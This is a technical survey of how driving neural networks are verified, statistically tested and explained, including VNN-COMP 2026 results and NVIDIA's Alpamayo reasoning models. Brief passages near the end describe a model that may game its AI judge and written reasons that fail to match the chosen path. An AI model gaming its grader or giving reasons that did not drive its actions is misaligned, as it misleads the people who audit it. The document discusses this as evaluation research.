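| $x_2-x_1+0.5$ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The lowest score computed by the interval method is negative, so the proof fails, although the network is safe. Write $d$ for $x_1-x_2$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If $d$ is at most 0.5, the score is $d+(0.5-d)-0.3=0.2$. If $d$ is larger, the score is $d-0.3$, which is more than 0.2. The true lowest score is therefore 0.2. The interval method underestimates it because it adds the lowest $h_1$, which requires $d=0.2$, to the lowest $h_2$, which requires $d$ to be at least 0.5.

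Such errors are always on the cautious side. A positive lower bound would have proved the network safe, but a negative one does not show whether it is safe or unsafe.

### How alpha-beta-CROWN tightens the bounds

The verification program alpha-beta-CROWN keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. It bounds them with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. In the example, $h_1$ always equals $d$. The input to $h_2$ is $0.5-d$, which can be positive or negative, but ReLU($z$) is never less than $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

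$$\text{score}\;\ge\; d+\alpha(0.5-d)-0.3\;\ge\;-0.1+0.3\,\alpha.$$

A slope of 0 gives −0.1, the same as the interval method, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, 0.2. The program searches for the slopes that give the best bound.

In larger networks even the best slopes may not be enough, so the program splits the problem into cases in which a neuron is either active or zero. Here, the second case is $d>0.5$ with $h_2=0$. The "beta" part of the method includes the condition $d>0.5$ when calculating the bound. Without it, the program would again combine $h_2=0$ with $h_1=0.2$ and get −0.1. Régnier and colleagues note that $n$ neurons can produce $2^n$ cases, so whether a proof succeeds usually depends on computing time.

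### What the 2026 competition proved

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares these programs on the same problems and equally priced hardware. Each program must prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

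Nearly a third of the problems concern one set of small text classifiers, and the winner solved all of them, which inflates its total of 94 per cent. Its results on image networks vary much more.

| Benchmark | Property to prove | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | The label stays the same when every pixel may change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when one pixel, several or all may change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
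| A reduced YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | The estimated distance is close to the intended one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor objects | The label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |

No program proved robustness in any of the traffic-sign problems. The three networks, trained on GTSRB, are unusual because their designers restricted most of their parameters to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The verification benchmark also uses only three images per network, so the result can't be generalised to all sign classifiers. But the 36 counterexamples conclusively show robustness failures in these networks, two of which are more than 95 per cent accurate on ordinary German signs.

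When Berghoff and colleagues tested their sign classifiers in 2021, they considered formal proofs inapplicable to the leading vision models because the methods didn't scale and could express few kinds of change. The VGG16 proofs show that a large number of parameters no longer rules out a proof. The limit on kinds of change has eased less. In the indoor benchmark, typical camera movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a car's camera probably moves more than that whenever the car hits a bump. The YOLO detector also uses a much smaller network than the original and works on images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

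### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. Some wrong proofs may also have gone unnoticed, because the competition accepts a proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the scores can't show whether ACT is better or has a bug.

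Rounding causes a subtler problem. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, the winner proved 34, but two other programs each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem has both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this because they give full points to a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001. A carmaker's chip may round differently from the verifier's computer, so an auditor should ask which arithmetic a proof covers. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately.

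### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's internal calculations. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The returned label can't change under any alteration with an $L_2$ norm below

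$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula holds because changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new distributions overlap. With two labels, the top label's probability can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. This bound stays above one half, so the top label stays the same, as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

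With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, for brightness values between 0 and 1. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this allows every value to change by about 3 brightness steps. A sticker that turns 100 values from black to white causes a change with a norm of 10, far outside the radius. The certificate doesn't cover rain or rotation either, unless the change they cause is within the radius.

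The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that runs the original network without noise gets no guarantee. It shows that the label stays constant, but the label may still be wrong. No one can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the tester estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives a usual false-certificate rate below 0.1 per cent and a workload of thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. At 10,000 runs per image, certifying 10 camera frames a second would take 100,000 runs a second.

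Noise lowers accuracy too. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet. One was 67 per cent accurate on unaltered images, and they could certify a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. For a radius of 3, they needed more noise, and the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent. But smoothing still seems to scale to larger models better than exact verification, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

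### Nobody can define every picture of a pedestrian

All these proofs require a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all images of a pedestrian. Régnier and colleagues add that people may not agree on whether someone in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, and that narrowing the definition enough to express it as a formula would harm the system's performance.

Verifiers therefore check robustness to a small set of changes to one labelled photograph. Even with proofs for 10,000 photographs, the next pedestrian the car meets will almost certainly produce an image that none of the proofs cover.

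In the vehicle-distance benchmark, a generator network draws a picture of a vehicle from five numbers: its distance and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can cover whole ranges of these five numbers, but covering whole ranges of raw pixel values would be infeasible. The proof applies only to pictures the generator can draw, so people still have to compare those pictures with real roads.

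Components with a few physical inputs are much easier to specify. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 of its verification problems. A carmaker could similarly try to prove that a learned cruise control never accelerates when the gap ahead is below a set distance. The proof would not show whether the perception software measured the gap correctly.

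### What follows from n tests without a failure

Statistical testing needs no formula for a pedestrian, because people can label each sampled image individually. Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each test and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

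$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sign classifier reads 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That may not be low enough, because a car that passes 20 stop signs a day could misread one every 50 days on average. One error in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent (4.7/$n$, where $n$ is the number of signs tested).

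For a whole car, the numbers become impractical. In 2016 the US research organisation RAND estimated how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule gives

$$n\approx\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that distance. One death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. By the same rule, Uber's roughly 50,000 drives on the Tempe route were weak evidence of safety. Even if all had ended safely, they could not have ruled out a fatal crash in one of every 17,000 drives.

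### TÜV AUSTRIA's test on a defined population

The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA centres its AI audits on this kind of sampling. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) requires a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels derived from the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The definition must describe the conditions of use, the technical requirements for the input (such as camera settings) and how to draw a sample, so that an outsider could repeat the test.

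The sampling method matters because average accuracy depends on the mix of cases, such as the mix of adults and children in pedestrian detection. In the white paper's example, a system inspects metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. It could score 80 per cent on a random sample while misjudging every red part. A sample with equal numbers of each colour would expose the failure, but its average would not estimate the system's accuracy in normal production.

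Sample size can also determine whether a system passes. Suppose the required accuracy is 90 per cent. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right fails the test, because a system with exactly 90 per cent accuracy would do at least that well 11.7 per cent of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right has the same measured accuracy but passes, because this chance drops to 3.2 per cent, below the usual limit of 5 per cent.

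The domain definition is a text, so it has some of the vagueness that makes formal proofs of pedestrian detection impossible. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore borrow a legal idea and ask how an average informed user would understand the text. Their audits also found more basic problems. Some developers planned to use a system throughout Europe but tested it only on data from German-speaking countries. Instead of recording operating conditions, others simulated them with image filters, much as the ZF and BSI team did with heavy rain.

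### Dependent samples, new places and new software

The 3/$n$ rule assumes that every test adds new information. With GTSRB's 30 or so frames per sign, 3,000 images show only about 100 signs. If all the frames of one sign succeed or fail together, the effective $n$ is 100 and the limit rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Likewise, a million test miles on one sunny motorway provide much less evidence than a million on varied roads.

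The limit also applies only to the sampled population. According to a formula from Schweighofer and colleagues, a change in conditions can raise the error rate by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new populations, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much they differ. If 2 per cent of the signs on a new route are of unfamiliar types and the rest match the tested population, a limit of 0.1 per cent becomes 2.1 per cent.

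Software updates are harder to deal with because the test result holds only for the exact parameters tested. Repeating the test for every version gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. If a developer submits 20 inadequate versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose planning the tests in sequence. In the strictest scheme, each version is tested at the full 5 per cent level, but once one fails, no later version can pass. A more forgiving scheme divides the 5 per cent in advance. Suppose the first version gets 2.5 per cent and the second 1.25. If the first version passes, its share carries over and the second is tested at 3.75 per cent. If the first fails, its share is lost and the second must pass at 1.25 per cent, which takes about a third more failure-free tests than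 at 3.75. Either scheme would soon become burdensome for a carmaker that sends out frequent updates.

### Sampling rare events more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic, then correcting for the exaggeration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

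$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in }x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the tester simulates 1,000 trips, half of them with such a cut-in. Each run with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If 50 of those runs end in a crash and all the runs without a cut-in are safe, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one crash in a million trips. Random sampling would need a million runs on average to produce one such crash. The weights also make it possible to estimate a failure rate for traffic, which an ordinary search for failing scenarios doesn't provide.

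The main objection is that the tester has to know $p(x)$, but traffic data on rare situations are scarce. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as assumed, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulations won't reveal the error. The method also misses failures in situations that the simulation never produces. If the traffic model has no people pushing bicycles across a main road at night, the estimated risk of a crash like the one in Tempe is zero, however many simulations the tester runs.

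## How can a driving model's decisions be explained?

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes before a zebra crossing. A woman is standing at the kerb beside a parked van, but she never steps into the road.

A developer needs details of the computation to find out whether the braking was a fault. If the network responded to the van's shadow rather than the woman, the developer can collect more pictures of shadows. An approval authority must judge how the car will behave at other crossings, so it needs an explanation that holds for many scenes. If another car hit this one from behind, a crash investigator would want a timed record of labels, forecasts and commands, like the one the NTSB compiled after the Tempe crash. Data recorders may supply part of that record. A passenger can probably use only a short sentence, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", and only if it comes in time.

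Fernández Llorca et al. find it unclear how regulators could set minimum requirements for explanations, because the right content, form and timing depend on who is asking. They also warn that explanations may increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A driver who has read sensible explanations at several crossings may watch the road less carefully at the next one.

The available methods differ in the access and computation they need and in what they explain. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the network. A backward pass calculates the gradients, which PGD attacks also use.

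| Method | Access needed | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Internal values and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Which regions raised the output? |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually dozens to hundreds of passes | How much did each pixel add, compared with a reference image? |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | One run per hidden region, often hundreds | Does the output change when a region is missing? |
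| Attention map | Internal attention weights | Almost nothing | Which inputs got the most weight in a layer? |
| Concept test | Internal values, gradients and labelled examples | A small classifier to train, then one pass per image | Does a named idea affect this kind of decision? |
| Counterfactual image | Usually gradients and an image generator | Often hundreds of runs | What change to the scene would have altered the decision? |
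| What-if forecast | Inputs that the tester can edit, and outputs | One run per change | How does a forecast depend on another road user? |
| Intermediate outputs | Signals inside the driving software | Almost nothing if the car already computes them | What did the car detect, and which paths did it rate as risky? |
| Decision tree | Detected objects and chosen actions | Almost nothing once built | Which conditions led to the action? |
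| Written reason | The model's text output | 70 milliseconds in one NVIDIA test | What reason does the model write for its path? |

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network calculates many feature maps, which are coarse grids whose high values mark where a pattern appears in the image. If $y$ is the output to be explained, such as a brake score, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, then

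$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly pattern $k$ pushes the brake score up, on average over the image. The saliency map $M$ then marks where the patterns with high weights appear.

Suppose one feature map responds to legs and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to painted stripes and has a weight of 0.1. In the cell where the woman stands, the values are 3 and 0, so the weighted sum is 1.5. In a cell on the crossing, they are 0 and 2, so the sum is 0.2. The saliency map is therefore bright where she stands and faint on the stripes.

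Because of the ReLU step, the map leaves out regions that lowered the brake score, such as a green light. The map is also coarse, because ResNet-18, the network in the ZF and BSI audit, typically reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a final 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels, so the woman and the edge of the van could easily share one. Even a sharper map would show only where the network responded, and a developer would still have to find out whether it responded to her legs, her bag or the kerb.

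### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even when an input matters a great deal. To see why, reduce the scene to two numbers between 0 and 1: $p$, how much of the pedestrian is visible, and $c$, how much of the crossing's stripes is visible. Suppose the car brakes whenever this score is at least 0.5:

$$F(p,c)=\min(1,\;2p+c).$$

When both are fully visible, $2p+c$ is 3, but the score is capped at 1. Hiding a small part of the woman doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, which makes her seem irrelevant.

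Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a reference input $x'$, often a black image, and fading in the real input $x$. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the total change in that value:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, $p$ and $c$ rise together from 0 to 1. During the first third of the fade, the score climbs, with gradients of 2 for the pedestrian and 1 for the stripes. After that, both gradients are zero. The pedestrian therefore contributes 2/3 and the stripes contribute 1/3. These add up to 1, the difference between the scores for the real scene and the black image. The contributions always add up to this difference, so a developer can use the method to account for the whole output.

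The choice of reference affects the result. With a black reference, a black pixel has $x_i-x'_i=0$ and gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. If a car stops for a pedestrian in a black coat, the explanation could therefore leave her out almost entirely. Repeating the calculation with a grey or blurred reference helps to reveal such omissions.

### Hiding parts of the scene

In occlusion, the tester covers one region of the image, usually with a grey patch, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. This needs no gradients, so an outside tester with black-box access can do it. A patch 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions across a 224-pixel image and 13 down, so a full map takes 169 runs.

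In the two-number example, hiding either the woman or the stripes leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough on its own. Hiding both lowers it to 0. A tester who hides one thing at a time might conclude that neither matters, so some methods hide many combinations. One of them calculates Shapley values, which average each item's effect over every order in which the items could be added to the scene. Here, whichever item is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so the woman and the stripes get 0.5 each.

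Integrated gradients split the credit for the same decision 2/3 to 1/3. Both calculations are correct, and the formula shows exactly how the model works. The results differ because either item alone would have been enough for the decision, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. An authority comparing two suppliers' maps therefore needs to know which method produced each.

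The separate runs also showed that this car would brake at an empty crossing, a fault that a bright patch on the woman would have concealed. That is more useful to a developer than the percentages. However, a street with a grey square in it is itself an unfamiliar image, so the output may change because of the square rather than what it hides. Filling the gap with plausible background reduces this problem but takes longer.

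### Attention maps and concepts

Many newer driving models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them using attention. Each patch has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, both lists of numbers. The part of the model that is gathering information has a query $q$. The weight on patch $j$ and the combined result are

$$a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{result}=\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

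where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights add up to 1, so an attention map may show 0.6 on the woman, 0.3 on the van and 0.1 on everything else.

An attention map requires little extra computation because the model already computes the attention weights. But a patch with a large weight contributes little if its value $v_j$ is small, and a large model has many layers, each with several sets of weights. Fernández Llorca et al. consider such maps useful for building intuition but limited as explanations, and call for methods that give robust causal explanations.

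All these maps point to places in one image. An approval authority may instead want to know whether the model takes account of something a person can name, such as a pedestrian facing the road. For a concept test, the tester collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't, and records the network's internal values for each. A simple classifier then finds the direction $v$ in those values that best separates the two groups. For a new image $x$ with internal values $h(x)$, the sensitivity of the brake score $y$ to the concept is

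$$S(x)=\nabla_h\, y\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

A positive number means a small push towards "facing the road" would raise the brake score. If this holds for 180 of 200 braking scenes, the concept probably affects the model's braking decisions. The tester should repeat the test with groups of random pictures, because some random directions also give lopsided results. The test covers only concepts that somebody thought of, and collecting the examples usually takes more work than running the calculation.

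### What would have kept the car moving?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The search looks for the nearest input $x'$ that leads to a different decision:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x),$$

where $f$ is the decision and $d$ measures the size of the change. In the two-number example the car keeps moving once $2p+c$ falls below 0.5. Starting from $p=c=1$ and measuring distance in a straight line, the nearest point on that boundary is $p=0$, $c=0.5$. The car would have kept moving if nobody had been there and slightly more than half of the stripes had been worn away. A passenger would find this baffling, but it shows a developer exactly what is wrong.

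Without further conditions, searching for the smallest change that alters a model's decision is the same as searching for an adversarial example. On a real image, that change might be a faint pattern over all the pixels, which explains nothing about how the model responds to pedestrians. Testers therefore restrict the search to realistic scenes, often by changing the few numbers that control a generator network instead of changing the pixels directly. A good result could show the same street with the pedestrian a step further from the kerb and facing away.

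Several such pictures can be correct at once. The car might also have kept moving if the van had been absent or the light had been green, and someone has to decide whether moving a person by a metre is a smaller change than removing a van. A generator can also introduce unintended changes. A simulator gives more control because the tester can move only the pedestrian and run the model again.

### Explaining a forecast

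The car may have braked because its motion predictor forecast that the woman would cross. Many predictors use attention between people and vehicles instead of between image patches. A large attention weight on an approaching cyclist would suggest that the predictor used the cyclist's position to forecast the woman's path. Fernández Llorca et al. describe SCOUT, a predictor whose designers displayed its attention and applied integrated gradients. In four scenarios, the results showed that the positions of the nearest road users were important. The designers had selected those scenarios carefully, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it gives a useful answer.

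In a what-if test, the tester instead changes the scene, by removing the cyclist or giving the cyclist another path, and runs the forecast again. If the woman's forecast path stays the same after the cyclist is removed, that forecast did not depend on the cyclist. WIMP, one of the predictors whose forecasts left the road on artificially bent maps, is designed to let users insert a hypothetical destination or a different set of neighbours. The test shows how the model behaves, which may differ from how real pedestrians react to cyclists.

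Other designers have tried to make the forecast itself easier to read. Fernández Llorca et al. cite an add-on layer that labels each forecast path with an intention, which its designers assessed with a survey. They also cite a predictor that combines several explanation techniques to help find and correct errors. For a planner that must react to six possible paths, a label such as "will cross" seems more useful than a heat map over the road.

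### Detected objects, cost maps and decision trees

Some driving software produces explanations as part of its normal work. A modular car already has a list of detected objects with their positions, and many ADAS screens show part of it to the driver. Some planners also use a cost map, a grid of the area ahead in which a high number marks a place the car should avoid. The planner adds up the costs $C$ along each candidate path $\tau$ and picks the cheapest:

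$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_{t} C(\tau_t,t).$$

If the path at constant speed has a cost of 12, with 9 of that from the cells in front of the woman, and the braking path has a cost of 5, then the car brakes because of those cells. A crash investigator can also see whether the detector missed an object or the planner gave it too low a cost. These signals are most useful if the planner depends on them. An end-to-end model can draw boxes around objects for display while choosing its path from other internal values. The boxes then show only what the model could detect.

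To turn such signals into sentences, researchers have borrowed from commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they see, how they assess it and what they intend to do. In an Oxford field study that Fernández Llorca et al. summarise, a research vehicle drove through city streets, recording sensor data and a driving instructor's commentary. The remarks included observations, plans, general comments and counterfactual statements. The team used this style as a model for a program that generates explanations from decision trees.

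A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no conditions that ends in an action. For the crossing, the first condition might be whether a person is within 2 metres of it, and the second whether the car will arrive in less than 4 seconds. If both hold, the action is "stop". The route through the tree gives the factual explanation that the car is stopping because a person is near the crossing and the car is less than 4 seconds away. Changing the answer to the first condition gives the counterfactual explanation that the car would have kept moving if nobody had been near the crossing.

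Human judges found the explanations of stopping and moving off more intelligible and plausible than those of sideways manoeuvres. This may be because a stop often has one visible cause, while a lane change may depend on the route, a gap in traffic and a slow lorry. The ratings don't show whether the explanations were correct, since a plausible sentence can still be wrong. The tree's explanation is exact if the tree itself drives the car, but if it only imitates a neural planner, it can give the wrong reason wherever the two work differently.

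Any explanation built on detected objects also repeats the detector's mistakes. Fernández Llorca et al. point out that if the car can't classify a new type of road user, an explanation based on the wrong label would mislead people. In Tempe, a program of this kind might have described the woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Fernández Llorca et al. propose that the car also assess whether its own functions are compromised and explain that too, but the methods for this still have to be developed.

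### Learning to write reasons

Neural networks can also learn to write explanations from examples. Researchers trained one on BDD-X, an early dataset from 2018 that pairs driving videos with human-written descriptions of what the driver did and why. The generated sentences are easy to read, but the people who described the videos had to infer the driver's reasons, and the network learns what people typically say about such scenes.

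NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) finds three faults in later collections of this kind. Some texts give vague advice, such as to be cautious, instead of a specific action. Some cite circumstances that didn't affect the decision, such as sunny weather. Others refer to events that happen after the decision, because the annotators saw the whole video. A model trained on texts with this last fault learns to give reasons that weren't available when the car had to act.

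For its own dataset, NVIDIA selected clips that contain a clear driving decision and marked the moment of that decision. The labels may use only what was visible before that moment. People or a labelling program choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, note the causes, and combine them into a short text. For the crossing, the decision would be "yield" and the cause would be a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. NVIDIA calls this kind of text a chain of causation. The dataset has 700,000 video segments.

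The resulting model is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs a driving path. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes this type from earlier language models that described or reasoned about driving without producing the path. NVIDIA's model first turns camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units a language model processes. It then writes the reason, one token at a time. Finally, a separate part called the action expert generates a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

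On a workstation graphics card, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that writes no reason. Writing 40 tokens took the extra 70 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

### Does the written reason match the path?

After this first training, the model could write that the car would stop and then move off, but plan a path that stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to raise the scores. A separate AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference text. A set of rules also compared the action described in the reason with the speed and steering of the path, and gave a 1 if both matched and a 0 if either didn't or if the rules couldn't interpret the text.

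| What the training rewarded | Grade of the reason (0 to 5) | Match between reason and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards, imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and matching paths | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, matching paths and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons improved the texts but made them match the path less well. Anyone who assessed only the texts would have preferred the second model to the first. Even with all three rewards, about one reason in six did not match the path. These results are for a small version of the model, with 500 million parameters, and larger versions may do better.

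The model's stated reason can also match the path without having influenced it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert uses the language model's stored internal state for every token, including image tokens. The path can therefore depend on the woman's position in the image even if the stated reason never mentions her.

The benefit to driving was modest. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model that wrote reasons left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for one that didn't. The distance between events for which the car was at fault barely changed, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. A good score in NVIDIA's simulator also doesn't require a large language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that beat both Alpamayo 1 (the current name of the R1 model) and its successor,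 Alpamayo 1.5, which have about 10 billion each. Carmakers therefore have to justify written reasons largely by their value as explanations.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released in March, can also answer a user's questions. Alpamayo 2 Super, which followed in August, adds named manoeuvres, such as "yield" or "stop", and boxes that link an answer to part of an image (NVIDIA, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*).

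These outputs give a developer more to check when looking for a fault. If the box for "pedestrian" surrounds a litter bin, the fault is probably in perception. If the box is right but the manoeuvre is "continue", the fault is more likely in the reasoning. If the manoeuvre is "yield" but the path speeds up, the fault is in the step that generates the path. NVIDIA promotes the models for this kind of diagnosis and expects the first production vehicles with compressed versions around late 2026 or early 2027.

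On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unusual scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that wasn't driving the car, did better with 0.502. Such a score can show that a model's reasoning suits the scene, but it is poor evidence of what made a particular driving model brake.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters for use in the car. It writes reasons only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. But if the model wrongly treats a dangerous crossing as routine, it may write no reasons at the moment crash investigators want to understand.

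NVIDIA grades the reasons with AlpaJudge, a model it calibrated against human ratings. It also uses AlpaJudge to choose training examples and provide rewards. A driving model trained this way may learn to produce whatever AlpaJudge scores highly, so an outside tester should grade the reasons with a different judge or with human raters.

The British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving in plain language, in 2023. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2023) that the model was "not perfect" and still growing. LINGO-2, from 2024, links the commentary to the driving. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, it combines camera images with the car's speed and route, and a language model then produces both a path and a commentary. Even though the same model produces both, the commentary can still leave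 out what determined the path.

By September 2026 Wayve was offering supervised automated rides in London through Uber, but this does not show that those cars run a LINGO model. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reported the same month that the driverless-car company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time. Speed matters as much as detail for a passenger at the crossing, because an explanation is of little use once the car has moved off again.

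## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

Suppose a car stops at a stop sign and the saliency map for its neural network highlights the sign. The map is faithful if the network relied on the sign. It is convincing if people who see it believe it, and useful if it helps someone do a job, such as finding a fault or taking the wheel in time.

None of these properties guarantees another. A program that draws a bright patch on every sign would convince most people, even if the network had relied on the junction behind the sign. A full printout of the network's calculations is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. A warning of an "obstacle ahead" may make a driver look up in time, even if the car braked for a shadow. Each property therefore needs its own test. Fernández Llorca et al. list the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations as an open problem in the field.

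### Scrambling the network

A faithful saliency map has to depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, working back from the output layer, and drew a new map at each stage. A randomised network can't recognise anything, so its map should look quite different from the original.

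Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. Both failing methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. These methods would outline a stop sign even for a network that had learned nothing, and the outline would look like a sensible explanation.

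In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

After the scrambling, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, so a person might have called it unchanged. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Auditors who judge maps by eye, as the ZF and BSI team did with its centred heat maps, could easily miss such a change.

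The scrambling test can rule a method out, but it can't show that a map is right, since even a pattern of random dots computed from the parameters would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task, as Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built images. An engineer should therefore repeat the check on the network and images being used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the 2018 tests to detectors, which are closer than classifiers to what a car uses.

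### Deleting what the map marks

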